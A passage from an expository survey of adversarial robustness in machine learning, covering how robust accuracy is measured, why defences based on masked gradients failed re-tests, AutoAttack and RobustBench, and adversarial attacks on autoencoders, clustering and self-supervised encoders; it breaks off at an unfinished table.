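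The measurements of dimension and distance also partly overlap. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to a noise image, the samples remain almost pure noise, so their ratio must be close to that figure. The 90% threshold also complicates the comparison, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even on photographs they classify correctly. It therefore selects a more extreme set of images for them than for ordinary networks. A better test would be to train networks for lower dimension without showing them any adversarial examples, and then attack them.

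The study's descriptive finding doesn't depend on the causal claim. A network can be right on 94.78% of test photographs while confidently assigning some noise-like images to each of its classes. Clean accuracy can't reveal this because the test set contains only photographs.

### Found failures as a measure of robustness

An adversarial example is a counterexample to the claim that the model is right everywhere within the budget. Anyone with the model can check it by running the model on the altered image and measuring the distance from the original. The counterexample holds even if the attack succeeded by luck or was based on a wrong explanation of why adversarial examples exist.

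The check also has to include whether the original label still fits the altered image, which is becoming a practical problem at high levels of robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. People also misread many of the altered images that this network got wrong. The attack had probably changed what those images showed, so their original labels were no longer a fair standard.

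Valid counterexamples set an upper limit on robust accuracy. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack breaks 400 of those, its robust accuracy on the set is at most 50%. If a second attack breaks 300, including 50 that survived the first, the limit drops to 45%. Results from different attacks can be combined because a single failure disqualifies an image, so further attacks can never raise the limit. Random tests usually miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

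A counterexample also shows where the model goes wrong. Wiyatno and colleagues compare adversarial examples to optical illusions, which psychologists have long used to learn how human vision works. Carlini and Wagner started from a completely black image and made the smallest changes that would cause a network to classify it as each digit in turn. None of the results looked like the intended digit, and the network classified the unaltered black image as a 1. The network evidently doesn't need a stroke to recognise a 1, which an error rate of 0.5% on real digits doesn't reveal.

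An unsuccessful search does not prove that the neighbourhood of an image contains no failure, because the attack may have missed one. Carlini and Wagner describe a network on which earlier attacks found almost no adversarial examples, though their own attack succeeded on every image. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because demonstrating it means showing that no attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If strong and varied attacks repeatedly find nothing, that gives some reason for confidence, but only a certificate, a proof that covers every input within the budget, can rule out a failure.

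## Re-testing models that were reported to be robust

After 2013, researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples and often reported that their models stayed accurate under attack. Other researchers then tried stronger attacks, and the accuracy of most of the models they re-tested fell close to zero. Clean accuracy rarely drops like this when re-tested, because repeating the test on fresh random inputs should give nearly the same figure.

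Clean accuracy can come out too high or too low by chance, and a larger test set reduces the error. Robust accuracy has a second source of error, the failures that an attack misses, and this one always makes a model look better than it is. Uesato and colleagues call the average loss at the points that an attack does find the surrogate adversarial risk. For a predictor f and an attack a, which returns a changed input within the budget, it is

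$$\hat{R}_{\varepsilon}(f,a) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell\big(f(a(f,x,y)),\,y\big)\big]$$

The loss at one point of a neighbourhood can't exceed the largest loss there, so the surrogate risk can't exceed the true one. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between them the model's obscurity to that attack:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(f,a) = R_{\varepsilon}(f) - \hat{R}_{\varepsilon}(f,a) \;\ge\; 0$$

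A model's accuracy under the attack used to test it can be higher than its accuracy under the strongest possible attack. Uesato and colleagues call this gap obscurity, and testing on more inputs doesn't reduce it. If a network classifies 750 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, the sampling error is about 2.7 percentage points either way, whereas the obscurity of one defence they re-tested was more than 65 points.

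Nobody can calculate obscurity exactly without knowing the true adversarial risk, but a second attack can show that it is large. If one attack leaves a model 75% accurate and another leaves it 10% accurate, the model's obscurity to the first is at least 65 percentage points. To judge in advance whether a test is likely to miss failures, Uesato and colleagues suggest supposing that the model has adversarial examples and asking whether the planned attack would find them.

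### Masked gradients

Many defences reported to be robust failed when re-tested. They had appeared robust because of gradient masking, which means that the model gives an attack no useful gradient, although its failures are still there. Any classifier's gradients can easily be masked. Suppose a network outputs only its top label instead of a probability for each class. Brightening one pixel very slightly almost never changes the label, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and a gradient-based attack such as PGD has no direction to follow. The network still makes the same mistakes on the same images. Designers often mask gradients unintentionally.

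Uesato and colleagues got round this with SPSA, an old optimisation method that needs only a model's outputs. It picks a random direction v, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and compares the attacker's objective J a short distance δ away on either side of the image:

$$g = \frac{J(x+\delta v) - J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\; v$$

The attack averages many such estimates to approximate the gradient, then takes steps as PGD does. Because δ is a finite distance, SPSA can detect a slope even where the exact gradient at x is zero.

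In 2018 the team re-tested five defences, each under the attack its designers had relied on and then under a stronger one:

| Defence | Images and L-infinity budget | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | below 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
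| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |

PixelDefend relies on the idea that adversarial images are improbable. Before classification, it uses a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to move each input towards a more probable version. This takes many optimisation steps, and the gradient almost vanishes when backpropagated through them. PixelDefend's designers considered a direct gradient attack impractical, and the strongest attack in their tests used FGSM images made for the undefended network. SPSA attacked the clean-up step and the classifier together as one function, without needing a gradient from either.

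The denoising network won a competition in 2017 against more than 100 attacks whose makers didn't know which defence they faced. Its designers also tested it with adversarial images made for the undefended classifier, and these hardly reduced the model's accuracy. But the denoiser and the classifier together are a longer neural network with usable gradients, so ordinary PGD through both of them reduced the accuracy to zero.

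### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Uesato and colleagues attacked the random resizing defence by averaging the gradient over many random choices of size and padding, which gave a direction that worked for most of them.

They also tested a detector that rejects any image to which the generative model assigns too low a probability. Set to reject 1% of ordinary images, it caught 99.7% of PGD examples made without regard to the detector. They then added a term to the attack's objective to favor images that were probable as well as misclassified. The detector caught none of the resulting images, and the generative model assigned them higher probabilities than the original photographs.

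In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. By 2020 designers knew to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues still broke thirteen recent defences whose designers had tried to do so.

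Some of the mistakes were simple. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a defence from a leading computer security conference that had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the speaker ran the designers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%. This meant the attack was moving in the wrong direction, so the speaker reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

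Masked gradients still make new defenses hard to test. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a final classification step that compares an image's features with class averages. Those averages depend partly on which label the network ranks first, so a tiny change to the image can change the result abruptly. Wang acknowledges that this hides the gradient and that a standard attack would give a false sense of security. The paper therefore proposes a test that makes adversarial images for several substitute models and tries them on the defended model. This is more careful than most of the evaluations that failed in 2018. However, an image that fools every substitute may not fool the defended model, so even a perfect search of the substitutes could miss the defended model's failures.

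### Training on the worst case

Only adversarial training came through the 2018 re-test with its figure almost intact. It changes the aim of training from a low average loss to a low adversarial risk:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x'_i:\,d(x_i,x'_i)\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x'_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst change to each training image. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing parameters θ that do well on the changed images. Training can't solve the inner problem exactly, so it uses an attack to approximate the solution. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, run ten PGD steps of size 2/255 on each CIFAR-10 image before each parameter update. Each update therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

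When an attack replaces the maximum, training lowers the surrogate risk. A network can lower this risk by becoming robust or by becoming harder for that attack to search. FGSM training can lead to the second outcome, so Uesato and colleagues checked whether PGD training had the same flaw. Their adversarially trained network was 51% accurate under SPSA, which was higher than its accuracy under PGD, and only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD.

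Unlike the defences that failed, adversarial training leaves the network with gradients that an attacker can use. Training needs those gradients too, to find the failures that the network should learn from, because gradient-free attacks such as SPSA are far too slow to run at every step. This doesn't prove that an adversarially trained network has few failures, but it removes the most common reason for an attack to miss them.

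One problem with adversarial training is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues, even though the training loss keeps improving and clean accuracy holds steady. According to Huang and colleagues, the most effective remedy so far is to add large numbers of artificial images to the training set, made by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Trained only on the real CIFAR-10 training images, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. When nine in ten of the training images were artificial, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

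### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Few readers have the time or skill to design an adaptive attack for every defence they read about. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square, uses only the model's outputs, so it can succeed where there is no gradient. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

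AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covers more than 120 models. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and don't run an optimisation loop on each input. The first rule would have excluded JPEG compression, the second random resizing and the third PixelDefend. The denoising network would have been eligible, but it had no protection against the gradient attacks in AutoAttack.

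A small demonstration by Croce and colleagues shows how both weak attacks and small samples can distort robust accuracy. A network classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. A simple PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 58%. The first of AutoAttack's PGD versions reduced it to 54%, and the second caused one more error, reducing it to 52%. On the whole test set, the same network's robust accuracy is 59.53% under all four AutoAttack attacks. The small sample happened to contain harder images, but it could have contained easier ones and raised the figure, whereas each stronger attack could only lower it.

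The leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each model, whatever the attack. For eleven adversarially trained networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, the developers had added one more attack to AutoAttack in their own evaluations. This lowered the figures by at most 0.13 percentage points. Models with an unusual extra component fared much worse:

| Model | AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy |
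|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the leaderboard's top network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, added to another network | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Network with a neural differential equation | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Network that keeps only its strongest signals in each layer | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the extra attacks were often designed for the unusual models but not for the ordinary networks. Still, it suggests that AutoAttack is close to the best available attack on ordinary adversarially trained networks and much less reliable on anything else. One network on the leaderboard has a certificate showing that at least 32.24% of its test predictions are correct under every change within the budget. AutoAttack's estimate is 32.64%, so it overestimates that network's robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

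The first row of the table also shows how an overestimate can persist. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that removing small variations in a network's internal features raised the AutoAttack record from 73.71% to 75.28%. A later attack used a smooth approximation of this operation when calculating gradients, and the accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the original network. But *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28% and calls this the most robust model.

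### The best scores on CIFAR-10

The speaker in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* remarks that progress looked roughly linear in 2020 and has since levelled off. The leaderboard shows the slowdown. These are the best entries from the years in which the record rose, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
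| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 entry is by Mądry and colleagues, who measured 45.8% robust accuracy for a similar network using twenty steps of PGD. Years of better attacks have therefore lowered the measured accuracy by less than two points. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020, and by about 8 points in the next four years.

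The 2024 network still topped RobustBench's list in 2026. It classifies 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly, but an attacker can make it misclassify more than a fifth of those. Wu and colleagues reported slightly better figures at a 2025 conference, with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack, for a model that is not on the list. They used a larger transformer than in their test of artificial images and trained it for ten times as many passes through the data.

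Robustness also has a cost in clean accuracy, and its apparent size depends on the comparison. The ordinary network that RobustBench lists for reference has 94.78% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points more than the top robust one, and 0% robust accuracy. Bunzel's reference is the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on record, at 99.50%, which is 5.8 points ahead. For 41 robust networks, Bunzel also found a published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design. The robust versions were less accurate by 7.9 points on average, with differences from 2.2 to 15.8. (The ordinary networks' figures come from other projects with their own training recipes, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.)

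Whether a robust network's lower accuracy on ordinary inputs is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. The top robust network is more accurate overall than the reference network once adversarial examples make up about 1.5% of inputs. It overtakes the 99.50% classifier at about 7.3%, if that classifier also has no robust accuracy. A developer can't work out either figure from the robust model's two scores alone, which is a good reason to adopt Bunzel's proposal that papers also report an ordinary model's accuracy.

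### One budget or a whole curve

The leaderboard's ranking depends on a single distance and budget. Many researchers would prefer the robustness-perturbation curve, the plot of accuracy against attack strength that Biggio and Roli recommended. If d(x) is the local robust radius of x, or zero if the model is already wrong about x, the curve over n test inputs is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\big]$$

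where the indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε is zero and can only fall from there. Minimum-norm attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, estimate d(x) but may settle for a change that is larger than necessary, so the measured curve can be too high but never too low.

Different attacks do best on different images, so Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine several in *Adversarial Frontiers* and keep the smallest change any of them finds for each image. Their algorithm starts with no attacks, then repeatedly adds the run that most improves the combined result for the computation it uses. They built these ensembles using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. They scored each method by how close its curve came to the lowest curve they could get from their whole pool of attacks.

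The largest ensemble scored at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models in L2 and 10 of the 13 in L-infinity. At the fixed budgets that AutoAttack normally uses, the ensemble found robust accuracies in L2 that were on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's, so some published L2 figures are probably too high. In L-infinity, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that all the attacks in their pool need gradients, so their method can't be trusted on models that mask their gradients.

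How well an attack performs can also depend on how it is implemented. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, used the same kind of score to compare 102 attacks. On CIFAR-10, one of AutoAttack's PGD versions scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A developer who used the second library could overestimate a model's robustness without doing anything obviously wrong.

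Scionis and colleagues argue that ranking models at a single perturbation budget gives unstable results. When they varied the L2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Some of this movement is unavoidable, since at a budget of zero the models are ranked by clean accuracy. In L-infinity, only one pair of models changed places at budgets above the standard one, so the usual L-infinity ranking is less arbitrary than the L2 result suggests.

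The choice of distance matters more. Developers usually train a network with the same distance and budget that the leaderboard will use to test it, and its robustness may not extend much beyond them. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first in L-infinity came sixteenth of 20 in L2. It was 66.5% accurate under AutoAttack at the usual L-infinity budget, but only 9.1% accurate at an L1 budget of 12. L1 adds up all the changes, so this budget lets an attacker move twelve pixel values from 0 to 1. A model trained against L1 attacks was 35.5% accurate in L-infinity and 52.0% accurate in L1.

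Changes that no attacker chose can also expose the specialisation. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network was 74.4% accurate, and the adversarially trained ones were between 22.0% and 38.8% accurate. Fog is an unusually bad case, since adversarial training improves average accuracy over the full range of such corruptions.

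RobustBench's organisers reply that the field had produced more than 3,000 papers without a clear picture of which defences worked. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and have to differ between models, whereas a common test makes results comparable. To guard against tuning to AutoAttack, the organisers invite researchers to submit better attacks. The re-tests support this arrangement. A standard attack can quickly expose a useless defence, and four published defences on the CIFAR-10 list score below 1.4%. But if a model has an unusual component, its AutoAttack score is weak evidence of robustness until someone has attacked that component directly.

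### Checking the altered images

Every figure in these tests depends on an altered image still showing its original class. We can't safely assume this at 8/255 on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, because people also misread many of the images that fooled the leaderboard's top network. Bartoldson and colleagues, who built that network, studied in 2024 how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount of training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises their finding that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fool people.

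If models can reach at most about 90%, the top network is about 16 points short of the limit rather than 26. To score 100% at this budget, a model would have to keep the original label even on altered images that a person would say show something else. Further gains on the leaderboard could then make models worse at recognising what is in an image.

Measuring accuracy over a range of budgets doesn't avoid this problem. Scionis and colleagues rank models by the area under the resulting curve, which they extend to the budget at which the model fails on every image under the best attack result for that image. Part of the area therefore comes from budgets larger than 8/255, where still more images may have lost their original class. A smaller budget would make the labels more likely to be correct, but it would also allow fewer of the changes that a real attacker might make.

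The direct remedy is to have people check the altered images and discard those that no longer fit their labels. This is much more work than labelling an ordinary test set, which people do only once because the same set serves every model. An attack produces different images for each model, so people would have to check a new set after every evaluation.

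## Adversarial examples for models trained without labels

An attacker of an image classifier looks for an input that the classifier will label wrongly, but many models never produce a label. An unsupervised model learns from unlabelled data, and it may compress images, sort records into groups, or turn photographs into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Because there are no recorded correct answers to check its output against, researchers have to define failure in terms of the model's own task.

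Most studies of adversarial examples for models trained without labels look for excessive sensitivity, where a small change to the input causes a large rise in the loss or a large change in the output. Others look for the opposite failure, excessive insensitivity, where a large change to the input barely changes the output. For example, a program that compresses scanned contracts is too sensitive if a few specks of dust make it output a different contract. It is too insensitive if it gives the same output for two different contracts.

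### Three attacks on autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an input x into a shorter list of numbers z, called the latent representation, and the decoder turns z back into a copy of x. Training lowers the reconstruction error, which is the distance between x and its copy, so the input takes the place of a label.

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a probability distribution q(z|x) instead of a single z, and the decoder works from a random draw. The loss has two parts:

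$$\text{reconstruction error} + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far q is from a fixed distribution p, usually a standard normal. This term keeps the representations of all images in one region, so nearby values of z give similar images and random draws from p give plausible new ones.

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, imagined two people who save bandwidth by sharing a VAE and sending each other only z. An attacker who has a copy of the VAE publishes a picture of a kitten. The sender compresses it, but the receiver's decoder produces a picture of the attacker's choosing, such as a request for money. To make an image x* that does this, the attacker minimises

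$$\lambda\,\|x^*-x\| + \mathcal{L}(x^*)$$

The first term keeps x* close to the original image x, the second measures how far the attacker is from the goal, and λ balances the two. Kos and colleagues tried three versions of the second term:

- Classifier attack: the attacker trains a classifier on the latent representations and uses its loss for a chosen wrong label. This requires some labelled images.
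- VAE-loss attack: the attacker picks a target image and uses the VAE's own loss, but measures the reconstruction error against the target's reconstruction.
- Latent attack: the attacker uses the distance between the latent representation of x* and that of the target, so the decoder plays no part in the search.

They tested these attacks mainly on a VAE-GAN, a VAE that trains alongside a second network to make its pictures sharper. On MNIST digits, the classifier attack made the added classifier, which had been 98.05% accurate, give every altered digit the label the attacker wanted. However, many of the reconstructions didn't look like the intended digit, so the attack had mostly exploited weaknesses in the added classifier. The latent attack made smaller changes, with an average L2 length of 2.96 instead of 3.36, and when the target was a 0, almost every reconstruction was a 0. Random noise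 of the same size had no significant effect on the reconstructions.

The best attack depended on the data. On MNIST, the VAE-loss attack did about as well as the latent attack but took three times as long because it ran the decoder at every step. On SVHN, which contains street-level photos of house numbers, the latent attack produced convincing zeros in about 85 of 100 reconstructions, compared with only about five for the VAE-loss attack. On CelebA, which contains photos of celebrity faces, the VAE-loss attack worked better.

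These changes are large compared with those that make classifiers fail. The average of 2.96 exceeds 2.83, the distance between the closest 4 and 9 that Goodfellow found in MNIST. Kos and colleagues show 12 altered house numbers. Two look like zeros, and two more can be read as either digit. If the altered picture shows a 0, a reconstruction that shows a 0 is correct.

### How much change counts as a failure

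Because a reconstruction can change by any amount, whereas a label either changes or doesn't, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, measured how close the output came to the attacker's target for different amounts of change to the input. They ran each attack at 51 settings of the constant that balances these two quantities, plotted the remaining distance to the target against the size of the input change, and took the area under the curve as the score. A score near 100 means that even large changes to the input barely bring the output closer to the target.

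A simple VAE scored 25 under attacks on its latent representation and 27 under attacks on its output, averaged over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. DRAW, a VAE that builds an image in steps and attends to one part at a time, scored 95 under latent attacks but only 47 under output attacks. Testing only the latent attack would have made DRAW seem almost immune.

An attacker may also want to spoil the output without having any target in mind. Kos and colleagues tried this by pushing the latent representation as far as possible from its starting point, but the attack usually failed, because nothing stopped the change to the image from growing too. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, fixed a budget instead:

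$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} \|J\delta\|_2^2$$

Here δ is the change to the image, and J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each latent value changes with each pixel. The formula treats the encoder as linear near the image, much as FGSM does with a classifier.

Their results show that the measured damage depends on whether one looks at the latent representation or the reconstruction. When they gave more weight to the KL term in some VAEs, attacks moved the latent representation less, but the reconstructions still resembled the attacker's target more than the original. They also attacked NVAE, a large VAE with many levels of latent variables, and measured similarity between pictures on a perceptual scale from 0 to 1. One attack produced faces that were 0.99 similar to the originals, but their reconstructions were only 0.25 similar to the originals' reconstructions. An attack on more levels moved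 the latent representation about three times as far, though part of that increase may come from counting more variables. The reconstructions nevertheless changed less, with a similarity of 0.46. The change in the reconstruction matters for a compression program, but not for a program that reads only the latent representation.

An attacker can also leave the input unchanged and alter the latent code z before it reaches the decoder. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, used PGD to search for the small change to z that most altered the decoded picture. For all three kinds of VAE they tested, picture quality fell as the allowed change grew. Autoencoders that output a single z were more robust than those that output a distribution.

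### Clustering

Clustering algorithms group similar data points. One common method, k-means, looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between each point and the centre of its group. Since the groups depend on all the data, an attacker who moves one point can change the group of another. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) calls the points that switch groups without being altered "spill-over" adversarial samples.

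An attacker can change which group a clustering method assigns a point to by moving a different point. For example, a method might split 0, 0, 8, 9 and 20 into two groups to minimize the sum of squared distances from each number to its group's mean. The best split puts 20 by itself, for a sum of 72.75. If the attacker moves the 9 to 11, the sum for that split rises to 94.75, and the best split now groups the unchanged 8 with 11 and 20, for a sum of 78.

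Chhabra and colleagues choose the point in one group that is closest to the centre of the other, then search for the change to it that maximises

$$\|YY^{\top} - Y'Y'^{\top}\|_F$$

The matrix Y has a row for each point and a column for each group, with a 1 in the column of the point's group, and Y′ is the same matrix after the attack. Each entry of YYᵀ is 1 if two points share a group and 0 if they don't. The formula therefore measures how many pairs the attack joins or separates, whatever the groups are called. In the five-number example, six of the ten pairs change. The attack also keeps the moved point from becoming an outlier, so a defender has no obvious reason to discard it. Chhabra and colleagues proved that spill-over can occur in k-means, and found it with two clustering algorithms on all four of their data sets.

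K-means makes no mistake by its own standard in the five-number example, because the new grouping is the best one for the new data. It counts as a failure only if the old grouping was right, which takes outside knowledge to judge. Chhabra and colleagues give the example of a tool that groups Android apps to find plagiarised ones, where an investigator can check which apps are copies.

An attacker may also want to spoil the whole grouping by adding a relatively small share of new points, or to hide malicious samples inside an existing group (Biggio, Ariu and Pillai, 2018, *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*). In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) attacked clustering methods based on neural networks by observing only their outputs, and significantly reduced the performance of Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs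 of faces.

### Encoders for general use

A contrastive encoder learns by comparing images. In SimCLR, a popular method, the training program makes two random variants of each photograph, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. It then adjusts the encoder to give similar representations to variants of the same photograph and dissimilar ones to variants of different photographs. Developers can later train a small classifier on these representations with relatively few labels.

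Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training*, attacked a related encoder f by moving an image's representation towards those of m training images from another class:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\|f(x_i) - f(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2$$

The encoder had learned without labels, but the attacker used them to choose the other class, and the final classification came from a vote among the 75 labelled images with the nearest representations.

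On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of about 8/255, predictions based on the encoder trained without labels stayed correct for 51.9% of the images that were classified correctly before the attack. The figure for a version trained with labels was 18.7%, although its clean accuracy was higher, at 92.0% against 84.6%. However, the attack looks weak. Strong attacks reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to 0% at this budget, but here even doubling the budget lowered the figure for the labelled version only to 15.4%. Some of the 51.9% could therefore be failures that the attack missed. A separate search for the smallest successful change also found that the encoder trained without labels took larger changes to fool, with an average L2 length of 0.667 against 0.378 for the labelled version.

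Many programs now share a few large encoders, so an attack on one encoder can affect every program that uses it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) calls such attacks "downstream-agnostic", because the attacker doesn't need to know what a program uses the encoder for. *Dithering Defense* (2026) accordingly tests DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, on several tasks at once, including classifying images, outlining objects, estimating depth and finding similar images.

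*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacks detectors of AI-generated images by changing the features their encoders produce. Neither PGD nor the paper's own, stronger attack had a success rate above 0.62 against the DINOv2 detector. The paper attributes this both to the stability of features learned without labels and to a detail of DINOv2's design, but the comparison can't separate the two effects. All three papers from 2026 look for excessive sensitivity.

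### Searching for the least similar input

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, turned the search around. For a classifier, they look for the most similar image that gets a wrong label:

$$\max_{\delta}\; I(x, x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j\neq y} Z_j(x+\delta) + \kappa \le 0$$

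For an autoencoder Φ, they look for the least similar image whose reconstruction is at least as close to x as the reconstruction of x itself:

$$\min_{\delta}\; I(x, x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-\Phi(x+\delta)\|_2 - \|x-\Phi(x)\|_2 + \kappa \le 0$$

Here, I is a measure of similarity, Z holds the classifier's raw scores, y is the right label, and κ is an optional safety margin, set to zero in the experiments. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Hsu and colleagues also allow a limit ε on the change to each pixel, but recommend setting it to 1, which imposes no limit.

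The measure of similarity is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If H stands for uncertainty, or entropy, then

$$I(X,Z) = H(X) - H(X\,|\,Z)$$

This definition applies to random variables, which take many values, and a pair of images is only one observation. Hsu and colleagues therefore make many observations from each pair. They pass both images through the first layer of the model, which produces a set of filtered versions of each, or they multiply both by a series of random matrices. They then train a small network T to give high scores to matched versions, which come from the same filter, and low scores to shuffled ones:

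$$I_\Theta = \sup_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T_\theta] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T_\theta}\big]$$

The estimate is higher when matched versions are easier to tell from shuffled ones. It reflects statistical dependence, not visual similarity. By the exact definition, a photograph and its negative share as much information as two identical photographs, because each determines the other.

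To solve the autoencoder problem, Hsu and colleagues combine the similarity and the condition in one formula, where f stands for the left-hand side of the condition:

$$\min_{\delta}\,\max_{c\ge 0}\; c\cdot\max\big(f(x+\delta),\,0\big) + I_\Theta(x,x+\delta)$$

For a classifier, the sign of the last term is reversed. The algorithm starts with δ and c at zero and repeats these steps, normally 40 times:

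1. Move δ a short way in the direction that lowers the formula, then clip any pixel value that has left its permitted range.
2. Estimate the mutual information again.
3. Shrink c slightly, then raise it in proportion to the amount by which the new image violates the condition.
4. If the new image meets the condition and beats the best result so far, save it.

The value of c grows while the image violates the condition, which focuses the search on repairing the violation, and shrinks once the image meets it, which shifts the focus to similarity. Carlini and Wagner's binary search reruns the whole attack for each value of c. In a test on an MNIST autoencoder, with 40 steps in total, binary search succeeded on 9% of images when it tried two values of c and on 93.5% when it tried four. The min-max algorithm succeeded on 99.9%.

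Hsu and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help. It may still not find the least similar image that exists.

### What the condition detects

The condition compares the reconstruction of the new image with the original image, not with the new one. Hsu and colleagues describe the results as inputs with low loss, but an autoencoder's usual task is to reproduce whatever input it receives. By that standard the loss is high whenever the change is large, as the triangle inequality shows:

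$$\|(x+\delta)-\Phi(x+\delta)\| \;\ge\; \|\delta\| - \|x-\Phi(x+\delta)\| \;\ge\; \|\delta\| - \|x-\Phi(x)\|$$

If the original reconstruction error was 0.1 and a change of length 2 leaves the reconstruction the same, the error on the new image is at least 1.9. The autoencoder is insensitive to the change, since it returns something close to the old image when given the new one.

Reconstructing the original 3 is a failure if the new image shows an 8. If the new image is the same 3 covered in noise, a clean 3 is exactly what people want from a denoising autoencoder. Both cases can meet the condition, and mutual information doesn't distinguish them, because adding noise also lowers it.

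The condition is also easy to meet. When κ is zero, the unaltered image meets it because the two errors are equal. A tiny amount of random noise should meet it about half the time, since it is as likely to reduce the error as to increase it. When Hsu and colleagues added random noise without any search, between 49% and 99.9% of the results met the condition. An attack success rate of 100% therefore means little without knowing how much the new images differed from the originals.

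### Does retraining show that the inputs were failures?

Hsu and colleagues' main evidence that these inputs are useful comes from retraining. They ran the search on every training image, added the results to the training set, and trained the model again from scratch. Where the search failed, they added a second copy of the original image. They also tried adding noisy copies instead. The table gives the reconstruction error on unaltered test images, using the better noise level where there were two:

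| Data and autoencoder | Original | With searched images | With noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
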